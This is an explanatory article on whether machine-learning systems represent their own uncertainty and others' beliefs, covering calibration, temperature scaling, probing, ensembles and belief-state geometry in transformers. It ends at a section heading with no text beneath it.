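# Whether machine-learning systems represent their own uncertainty and the beliefs of others

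## What it means for a network to represent uncertainty or a belief

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training on examples rather than by rules a programmer wrote. Such networks recognise images and answer medical questions, but they also make mistakes, which are often as fluent as their correct answers. Researchers therefore want to know whether the numbers a trained network computes include a usable record of its uncertainty. They also want to know whether a network that processes a story, or a conversation with a user, tracks the mistaken beliefs of a character or the user.

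The question matters for reliability because a system that can detect its own ignorance can act on it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical system that should answer "I don't know" and refer the case to a doctor when the evidence conflicts or key information is missing. The question also matters for transparency because the easiest way to inspect a system is to ask it. Overseers can use a model's account of its own confidence if that account follows what happens inside the model. If the account is merely plausible text, a confident tone carries no information, but people may trust it anyway. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) warns that users may rely more heavily on answers that express no doubt.

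### From text to a probability

Much of the evidence comes from large language models, which are programs that continue a text. Most are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer contains an attention component and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "she" can receive information from the name it refers to. The MLP processes each position separately and often supplies stored facts.

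*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, explains that the attention and MLP parts of a layer each add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. The vector after a layer is therefore the vector before it plus these two outputs. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. They call the numbers that a network computes while processing one input its activations.

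After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If there were only three candidate tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation.

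The probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words at each step are the obvious first place to look for its uncertainty, but they also reflect other things, such as the choice of wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The" because both are good ways to begin the same answer.

### Two kinds of not knowing

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the thing predicted, and more learning cannot remove it. Someone about to toss a fair coin should give heads 50%, however many past tosses they have studied. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or learning could reduce it. Someone who can't remember which of two years a treaty was signed in may also give each year 50%, but they could look up the answer. Many real cases involve both kinds. With a bent coin of unknown bias, a hundred tosses reduce the uncertainty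 about the bias but leave most of the uncertainty about the next toss.

Both people in the example said 50%. A listener cannot tell from a single probability which kind of doubt produced it, even though only the person who forgot the date has a reason to check.

A system is calibrated when its probabilities match the frequencies of outcomes, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If a system gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, there is only one bin, and the error is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If it gives ten more at 60% confidence and six are right,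 the second bin has no gap, and the error falls to 0.1.

Calibration doesn't measure whether confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which users usually care about. The usual measure of this ability, called discrimination, is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions where the model was also overconfident.

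A system can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If a system gives each of the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong, a confidence of 70%, its calibration error is zero. But all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its confidences can't help a user tell which three answers to distrust, and rescaling them wouldn't help, because equal confidences would stay equal. If a second system gives the seven right answers 99% and the three wrong ones 95%, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its average confidence of nearly 98% exceeds the true success rate by about 28 percentage points. A warning on every answer below 97% would still make this system very useful, because it would flag exactly the three wrong answers.

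### Readable, used, reported, acted on

A network's activations might contain information about its ignorance even where the output probability is a poor guide. Four claims about this information are easily confused, and evidence for the first does not establish the others. The first is that the information is *readable*, meaning that someone with access to the activations can recover it. The second is that the network *uses* it, so that changing it changes the output. The third is that the network *reports* it truthfully when asked. The fourth is that the network *acts on* it, for example by declining to answer or asking for help.

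Researchers test whether information is readable from a network's activations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the information from those activations. They run the network on many examples with known labels, record the activations at some layer and fit the classifier to them, without changing the network's weights. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a translation model, in which a probe can test whether the first layer carries information about the input's language, English or French.

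A probe's good score on fresh examples shows that the information is available in the network, but Barez and colleagues list several reasons why it shows no more than that. The information may be left over from an earlier stage of the computation and unused by later stages. A powerful probe may also succeed through its own capacity, so careful experimenters train the same probe on random labels and check that it does much worse. Finally, the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property of interest. This is a real concern for uncertainty. In SelfAware, a test set for whether models recognise unanswerable questions, the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and are worded differently. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a probe trained on SelfAware scored only 0.76 on a second set, which used the same factual questions for real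 and invented countries. A probe trained on the second set scored 0.64 on SelfAware, where guessing gives 0.5. Some signal survives the change of wording, but much of the original success did not require access to the model's internals.

Testing whether a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention, because the question is causal. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, replaces some activations in one run with those from the other, and lets the computation continue. If the output shifts towards that of the other input, the transplanted activations help to cause it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares patching with probing in an image model that counts black shapes on a grid, using pairs of images in which one has two shapes and the other has only one of them. In the final layers, a probe could read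 the total count at a shape's position more than 90% of the time, but transplanting those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at that position, but transplanting the activations changed the answer from one to two. Although the experiment used a single model and toy images, it is a clear example of information that a probe can read but that does not affect the model's answer.

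A network can also use a representation only partly. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave language models questions whose text contradicts common sense, for instance by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer supported by the text in about 97% of cases, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right about half the time. In a late layer of one model, Ding and Zhang erased the direction in activation space that separates a causal question from its reversed twin. On ordinary commonsense questions, this removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the twins, so the direction contributed to the computation. But pushing the activations along it did not reliably change the yes-or-no answers.

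To test reporting and action, researchers compare a model's internal signal with what the model writes or does. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) probed Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases. The probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, while the model's written replies flagged 45% of the hazards, or 73% under a refined rule for interpreting the replies. Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour, but they calculated it by subtracting a detection rate from a ranking score, which are on different scales. A physician wrote half of the cases, 66% of which were hazardous, while the other half were real patient messages, 6% of which were hazardous. A classifier that only distinguished the two sources would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The model did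 miss many hazards, but how much it "knew" about them is less certain than the probe's AUROC suggests.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment that bears on all four claims. The experimenters gave small language models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step, such as a number one too high or ten times too large. A linear probe detected the tampering with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and above 0.91 even for kinds of error missing from the probe's training. But the models did not report it. The four models in standard mode never hedged across 258 problems each, and when asked for a confidence score, their replies collapsed to two extreme values with indistinguishable error rates. Although the tampering was detectable inside the models, it still lowered their accuracy by 4 to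 8 points, from only 23–31% on clean problems.

Goel and colleagues did no patching to test whether the model uses this information, and they claim only that it is decodable. One of their results is mild evidence that the model doesn't use it. When they made the model redo the faulty step, the share of tampered problems that the probe flagged fell from at least 96% to under 40%, but the model gave no more correct answers. These models were weak at the underlying arithmetic, so noticing an error may not have helped them much, and stronger models could well behave differently.

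Such cases do not establish that networks contain a great deal of hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most of the "hidden knowledge" in earlier probing work to a badly adjusted readout. Suppose a model gives the word "true" a probability of 90% after true statements and 60% after false ones. It will answer "true" every time, but its output probabilities still separate the two groups perfectly, so no probe is needed to tell them apart. The knowledge that remained hidden after any possible correction of the output probabilities accounted for between 0.008 and 0.076 of AUROC.

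### One's own mind and other minds

Psychologists use the word metacognition for monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking and adjusting one's behaviour accordingly. Writers on language models use it more loosely, and Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that there is "not a clear definition". Some papers apply it to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its own draft. Others mean an estimate of competence drawn from internal representations, and still others mean an internal belief that one knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A model can revise a draft on request without any internal record of doubt, whereas metacognition in the psychologists' stricter sense requires it to act on information about its own state.

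Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to oneself and others, and to predict behaviour from them. According to Steyvers and Peters, people's understanding of their own minds differs from their understanding of other people's because they have privileged access to their own thoughts, which they do not have to anyone else's.

The best-known test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave to children in 1985, using two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child followed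 the story.

The test depends on Sally being wrong about where the marble is. If Anne had left it alone, a child with no notion of belief could answer correctly by naming the marble's actual location, since Sally would expect it to be there too. After the move, the marble is in the box but Sally believes it is in the basket, so predictions based on the facts and on her belief differ. A false-belief task is any test built on this difference. It also needs a companion story in which Sally watches the move, because otherwise the rule "name the first hiding place" would be enough to pass.

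A probe trained to detect where Sally thinks a marble is from a network's activations may only be detecting where the marble is, if she is right in every training story. The experimenter has to train and test the probe on stories in which her belief is false, and then intervene on the activations to find out whether the network's prediction about Sally depends on them.

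## The output probabilities of an image classifier

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog and fox. Its last layer computes one score per class. Softmax, the same function that produces a language model's word probabilities, then converts the scores into percentages. If the scores for a photo are 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the percentages are about 94%, 5% and 2%. People usually read the largest percentage as the network's confidence in its answer.

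Softmax alone does not justify that reading, because it turns any three numbers, including the scores of an untrained network, into positive percentages that sum to 100. Any meaning the percentages have comes from training.

### What training puts into the percentages

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty on labelled images. The standard penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. For the photo above, the penalty is about 0.07 if the label is "cat" and about 3.1 if it is "dog".

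On average, this penalty is lowest when the percentages are accurate. Suppose that 70% of the photos with a certain blurry shape show cats and the rest show dogs. A network that gives all of them 70% for cat has an average penalty of 0.61, and any other percentage gives a higher average. At 94%, for example, the average is 0.89, because the penalty for each dog photo is much larger. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The output of a well-trained classifier can therefore represent aleatoric uncertainty.

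Epistemic uncertainty is harder to capture because training ends with a single set of weights, although many others would have fitted the training images equally well. Suppose every training photo of a cow has grass in the background and every photo of a camel has sand. A network that relies on the animal's shape and one that relies on the background could both classify all these photos correctly, yet disagree about a cow on a beach. Which one training produces depends partly on the random starting weights. The trained network has no record of the alternative, so it may give the beach photo a 99% probability of being a cow or a 99% probability of being a camel. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that a model can be uncertain in its predictions even when its softmax output is high.

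### Calibration and temperature scaling

Many networks of the 2010s gave percentages that were too high even on familiar kinds of image. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos in 100 classes. One was LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and the other was a 110-layer version of ResNet, a design from 2015. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error was 0.165, compared with LeNet's 0.049.

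Guo and colleagues removed most of this error with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 2 turns the scores (4, 1, 0) into (2, 0.5, 0), and the percentages become about 74%, 16% and 10%. The experimenter chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images held back from training. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy do not change. The table gives calibration errors for some of the image classifiers Guo and colleagues tested.

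| Dataset | Network | Error before | Error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| Birds (200 species) | ResNet, 50 layers | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Street View house numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.004 | 0.002 |

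Calibration was worse in networks that were deeper or wider, that used batch normalisation (a step that standardises activations during training), or that were trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues say they "cannot claim causality", but they offer a plausible mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its scores. Doubling (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) raises the probability of cat from 94% to 99.7% and cuts the cross-entropy on a cat photo from 0.07 to 0.003, without changing the answer. A large network can do this for almost every training photo, but it will still misclassify some new ones, now with very high confidence. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images was rising.

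A temperature corrects the overall level of confidence, but it adds no information about any particular image. With only two classes, it doesn't change the ranking of images by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. The temperature also works well only on images like those used to choose it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on photos distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Researchers call such a change in the data a distribution shift. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error low on clean and slightly distorted photos, but the error rose significantly as the distortion increased.

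### Newer classifiers

Several more recent classifiers are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three newer designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) when it compared them with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified more photos correctly than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but its calibration error was larger (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016, so this miscalibration was also easy to correct on ordinary photos.

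When Hekler and colleagues distorted the photos, the newer networks made more mistakes, but their calibration error fell. Hekler and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel, rather than to an ability to detect unfamiliar images. Distortion tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which brings an underconfident network closer to calibration. Suppose a network has 80% average confidence and 90% accuracy on clean photos, and distortion lowers these to 74% and 75%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 1 because confidence fell by only 6 points while accuracy fell by 15.

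Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence and therefore this accidental protection. At the two strongest levels of distortion, EVA's calibration error was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

The pattern also did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted two of the newer designs and two older ones to ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images. When they distorted the skin images, calibration error rose with the number of mistakes, including for the newer designs. They infer that the newer designs' good calibration on distorted ImageNet photos comes from training, particularly on vast numbers of similar photos, rather than from the architecture.

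*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) still describes modern high-accuracy networks as systematically overconfident, but it relies on Guo and colleagues for this claim, so the direct measurements by Hekler and colleagues are better evidence about the newer designs. The paper's more original objection is that existing correction methods assume each image has one correct label, whereas people often disagree about an image. For example, six out of ten people might see a cat in each of a set of blurry photos, while the dataset records only the majority answer. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 60% matches the people, but calibrating it against the recorded labels would push that probability towards 100%, erasing the aleatoric uncertainty that the network had represented well.

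### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines inputs that, unlike distorted photos of familiar objects, resemble nothing in the training set. Its result covers networks built with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

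Such a network is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing factor eventually moves the input into a region it never leaves, because the regions are finite in number and each is convex. From then on, each score changes linearly with the factor, and the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. If we ignore the constants, multiplying the input by ten turns scores of (4, 1, 0) into (40, 10, 0), and softmax then gives the first class all but about one part in ten trillion of the probability.

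Hein and colleagues prove that multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor pushes the network's confidence as close to 100% as one likes. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two class scores differ only by a constant within a region where the network is linear. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this, because the gaps between them still grow without limit. In radial basis function networks, scores depend on the distance to stored training points. Far from all these points the scores approach zero, so all classes get nearly equal probabilities. Whether a softmax classifier gives high confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the kind of network.

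Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, which have a maximum brightness, so they also measured confidence on valid images. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test photos. Its average confidence was 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, and 83% on blurred random noise. Both values are far too high, but confidence still separated test photos from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85, so the output contained some information about whether an image was unfamiliar. This information was fragile, though. When the researchers searched for small changes to the noise images that would raise confidence, the average reached 100%.

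They then retrained the network to give all classes equal probability on noise images and on the nearby images it classified most confidently. This reduced its confidence on house numbers to 26% without lowering its accuracy. Its confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100 photos, which show different classes but look much like the training photos. The network learned to have low confidence on unusual-looking images, but not on ordinary-looking photos of classes it had never been trained on.

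### Several networks instead of one

The alternatives that ordinary training discards can be recovered, at a cost. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed set of weights with a probability distribution over many possible sets. The experimenter starts with a prior distribution, and the training data turn it into a posterior distribution, which favours the settings that fit the data. To classify an image, the Bayesian network averages the predictions of all these settings:

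p(class | image, data) = ∫ p(class | image, weights) p(weights | data) d(weights)

For the cow on the beach, the average would include networks that rely on shape and networks that rely on background, and would come out well below 99%. No computer can calculate this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Variational methods do this by fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani object that the variational methods of the time doubled the number of parameters and took longer to train. Ovadia and colleagues later found a variational method very promising on handwritten digits but difficult to get working on ImageNet.

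Gal and Ghahramani proposed an approximation that needs less computation. Many engineers already used dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the network does not fit its training data too closely. They normally switch it off after training, but in dropout sampling they leave it on and run the same image through the network repeatedly, with different activations set to zero each time. The differences between the outputs are used to measure uncertainty. This requires no change to a network trained with dropout, but each image needs many runs. Gal and Ghahramani used 100 in their main example with images, and found in another task that 10 could give a reasonable estimate.

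In that example, they gradually rotated a handwritten 1. The network classified the first five of twelve images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images in the middle, individual runs could give a class almost any probability between 0 and 100%. A single run might have given 5 a high probability, but the spread across runs showed that a person should check the image.

A deep ensemble is simpler still. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained several networks with the same design on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' percentages. Five networks need about five times as much storage and computation as one, although they can be trained in parallel.

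Disagreement between the members can distinguish two situations with the same average output. If two networks each give an image 50% for cat and 50% for dog, the average is 50%, and both outputs indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one network gives 99% for cat and the other gives 99% for dog, the average is again 50%, but each output indicates that the image is clear. According to *JUCAL* (2026), the diversity of the members describes epistemic uncertainty, while each member's own output estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

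Researchers often express this difference using entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. A 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. The usual formula is:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

When both networks give each class 50%, the result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. When they give 99% to opposite classes, each has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so the result is about 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits. Disagreement is also useful far from the training data, where each network may still give almost 100% to one class. If those classes differ, the averaged probabilities stay much lower.

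Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to networks that had learned only digits. As they added networks to the ensemble, its predictions for the letters became more spread out, whereas dropout sampling still classified some letters with very high confidence. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for an ensemble of five.

Ovadia and colleagues compared these methods under distribution shift, using image, text and advertising data. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Ensembles of ten networks did best on most measures, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in a single network gave no comparable improvement, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its size. But the variational Bayesian method did best on handwritten digits, and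 dropout sampling overtook the ensembles on one measure when the advertising data were heavily altered. Dropout also generally did better than temperature scaling on distorted photos.

### Does disagreement isolate epistemic uncertainty?

Good performance under shift does not show that disagreement measures only lack of knowledge. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers a frequentist justification for using ensembles to measure lack of knowledge, as an alternative to the Bayesian one. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier reports that ensembles and dropout sampling approximately separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but it also cites work that questions whether dropout sampling is accurate enough to do so.

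Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt dropout. They argue that any sensible approximation to a Bayesian posterior must depend on the training data, but engineers often fix the dropout rate without using those data. Gal and Ghahramani found, however, that rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost the same uncertainty by the end of training, in an experiment that extrapolated about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In the same experiment, the uncertainty kept growing with ReLU as the predictions moved away from the measurements, but stayed bounded with tanh, an operation whose output levels off for large inputs. The measurements were the same in both cases, so the estimate reflected the network's design as well as what the data left uncertain.

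Ensembles have a related weakness, because their members share a design and a training set. *JUCAL* notes that the members are not statistically independent if the training set itself is treated as random. In the cow and camel example, the background may be so much easier to learn than the animal's shape that all five networks rely on it. They would then agree that the cow on the beach is a camel, and the formula would give almost no epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, in the test with letters, the ensemble agreed most about the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. So while disagreement is good evidence that the data leave a question open, agreement is much weaker evidence that the networks have learned the right answer.

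The formula also assumes that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) states this assumption and compares the subtraction with methods based on distance. In one of these, the epistemic uncertainty of a new input is its distance from the nearest class centroid, the average position of a class's examples. An ensemble's disagreement can be found only by comparing its networks, so no member has access to it when computing its own output. Measuring distance between activations would need only one network and a stored list of centroids. The distance could flag an unfamiliar image even when the softmax output is almost 100%, because softmax compares the class scores only with one another.

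## A transformer that tracks the hidden state of a random process

A language model receives its evidence token by token, rather than all at once like an image classifier, so its uncertainty should change as the text goes on. To check a network's internal record of uncertainty, an experimenter needs to know the correct uncertainty, which nobody can calculate for ordinary English. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, therefore trained small transformers on artificial random processes, for which a short formula gives the correct probabilities at every step.

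### The ideal observer

A hidden Markov process is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a symbol and then stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and each persists with probability 0.9. A emits "1" with probability 0.8 and otherwise "0", while B emits "1" with probability 0.3. An observer who knows these numbers, but not the starting state, begins with 50% for each. If the first symbol is "1", Bayes' rule multiplies each state's probability by the chance that this state would emit "1", and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

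P(A | "1") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.727

The process may then switch. It will be in A at the next step if it was in A and stayed, or was in B and moved:

0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 ≈ 0.682

A emits "0" with probability 0.2 and B emits it with probability 0.7. If the second symbol is "0", the probability of A falls to 0.136 / (0.136 + 0.223) ≈ 0.380, and the forecast for the following step is 0.404. If the same two symbols had come in the opposite order, the forecast would have been 0.505. The observer can't just count symbols, because the process has had more time to switch since the older ones were emitted.

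Shai and colleagues call the observer's current probabilities the belief state, and write the whole update as:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* emits the symbol *x* and moves to state *j*. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. For the symbol "1" in the example, the rows of the table are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives a probability of 0.682 for A.

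### Finding the beliefs in the activations

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state and the centre for equal probabilities. The ideal beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a figure containing ever smaller copies of itself, because the observer repeatedly applies the same three updates.

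The transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol and was never given the states or their probabilities. After training, Shai and colleagues ran all possible input sequences through it, recorded the 64 numbers in the residual stream after the last layer, and calculated the ideal belief for each sequence. They then fitted a linear regression, belief ≈ W × activations + c, with the same W and c for every sequence. The plot of the regression's output closely matched the fractal.

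A regression with 64 inputs might produce an attractive figure by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, pairing each set of activations with the belief for some other sequence, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did.

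The fractal alone is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that in Mess3 the next-symbol probabilities and the beliefs are linearly equivalent. A network has to compute those probabilities anyway, and the same regression would find the fractal even if the network represented nothing else. A better test needs a process in which different beliefs give the same next-symbol probabilities.

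### Why predicting one symbol requires more than one symbol's worth of belief

Shai and colleagues illustrate such a case with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. Both should give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0. The first observer's uncertainty is aleatoric, while the second is uncertain because they don't know where the process is in its cycle.

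If "01" and "10" are each followed by 0, the symbol after "010" must be 0, while the symbol after "100" must be 1. A network that treated "01" and "10" as equivalent would predict the next symbol just as well but would predict the one after it badly. Because training penalises errors at every position, it rewards keeping the distinction.

This argument applies most strictly to recurrent networks, which pass a fixed-size memory from one step to the next and can't recover what they discard. A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier symbols, and Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They tested a transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer has 36 possible belief states, many of which lead to the same forecast.

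A regression on all the layers of the trained transformer together recovered these beliefs, though no single layer held them in linear form. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the ideal ones, with an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, so 1 is perfect.) They matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The regression was fitted to the ideal beliefs, which favours the higher figure, but it could not have separated beliefs with identical forecasts if the activations had contained only the forecasts. The last layer can lose these extra distinctions because it only has to supply the next forecast.

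### How attention carries out the update

Shai and colleagues did not test how the network computes its beliefs. The Bayesian formula calculates each belief from the previous one, whereas a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) investigated how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 compute their beliefs.

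They found that attention adds up one vector for each symbol so far, and each vector points towards a corner of the triangle. A symbol's weight hardly depends on which symbol it is, and shrinks by a constant factor with every step back. If the process has a probability *x* of moving to each of the other two states, this factor is 1 − 3*x*. With *x* = 0.15, the factor is 0.55, and a symbol five steps back has about 5% of the weight of the latest one.

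Attention therefore treats each symbol as separate evidence and adds the corrections, which is not quite what Bayes' rule requires. In the example with states A and B, suppose the first two symbols are both "1". Taken alone, the latest symbol raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.727, and the earlier one raises it from 0.5 to 0.682. Adding both corrections gives 0.909, but the ideal observer's answer is 0.851. A third "1" would take the sum above 1, which is impossible for a probability. In the trained transformers, the MLP after the attention step reshapes the distorted figure formed by these sums into one close to the ideal fractal.

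The theory also predicted that a single attention head (one of the units that make up an attention component) would fail when *x* is above one third, which would have been hard to guess otherwise. In that range, 1 − 3*x* is negative, so a symbol should count alternately for and against a state as it gets further back in the sequence, but attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head did perform worse on such processes, and adding a second head solved the problem.

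### Larger models and ordinary text

Balcells and colleagues looked for the same beliefs in six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters (such as "F Q V F Q") from each of 40 hidden Markov processes, most of them newly designed. The models had to infer the process from the prompt, and their predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. From then on, linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered the beliefs more accurately than any linear readout of the true next-symbol probabilities could.

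Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those corresponding to a different belief. In the later layers, this moved the predictions to what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. This is evidence that the models use the beliefs, although the researchers accept that the effect could come from the next-symbol forecast contained in each belief. The high R² values are also somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because probes did surprisingly well even on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before.

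The evidence from natural-looking text is more modest. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary prose while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction was the hidden state, which lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the resulting text and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer.

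The best layer gave an R² of 0.49 and identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A second transformer, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first transformer's success therefore came from recognising the style of each state, and only the remaining 0.08 of its R² can come from having learned how the states follow one another.

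Real language would involve a vast number of hidden states, and Shai and colleagues note that a full belief about them would not fit in the residual stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that networks save space by storing beliefs about independent parts of the world separately. A joint belief about ten independent variables with three values each needs 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, but ten separate beliefs need only 20 in total. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (*Beliefs in feedback*, 2026) found such separate beliefs in transformers trained on the joint behaviour of two simple interacting agents, and could change only the belief about one agent's hidden state.

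### Uncertainty about the process itself

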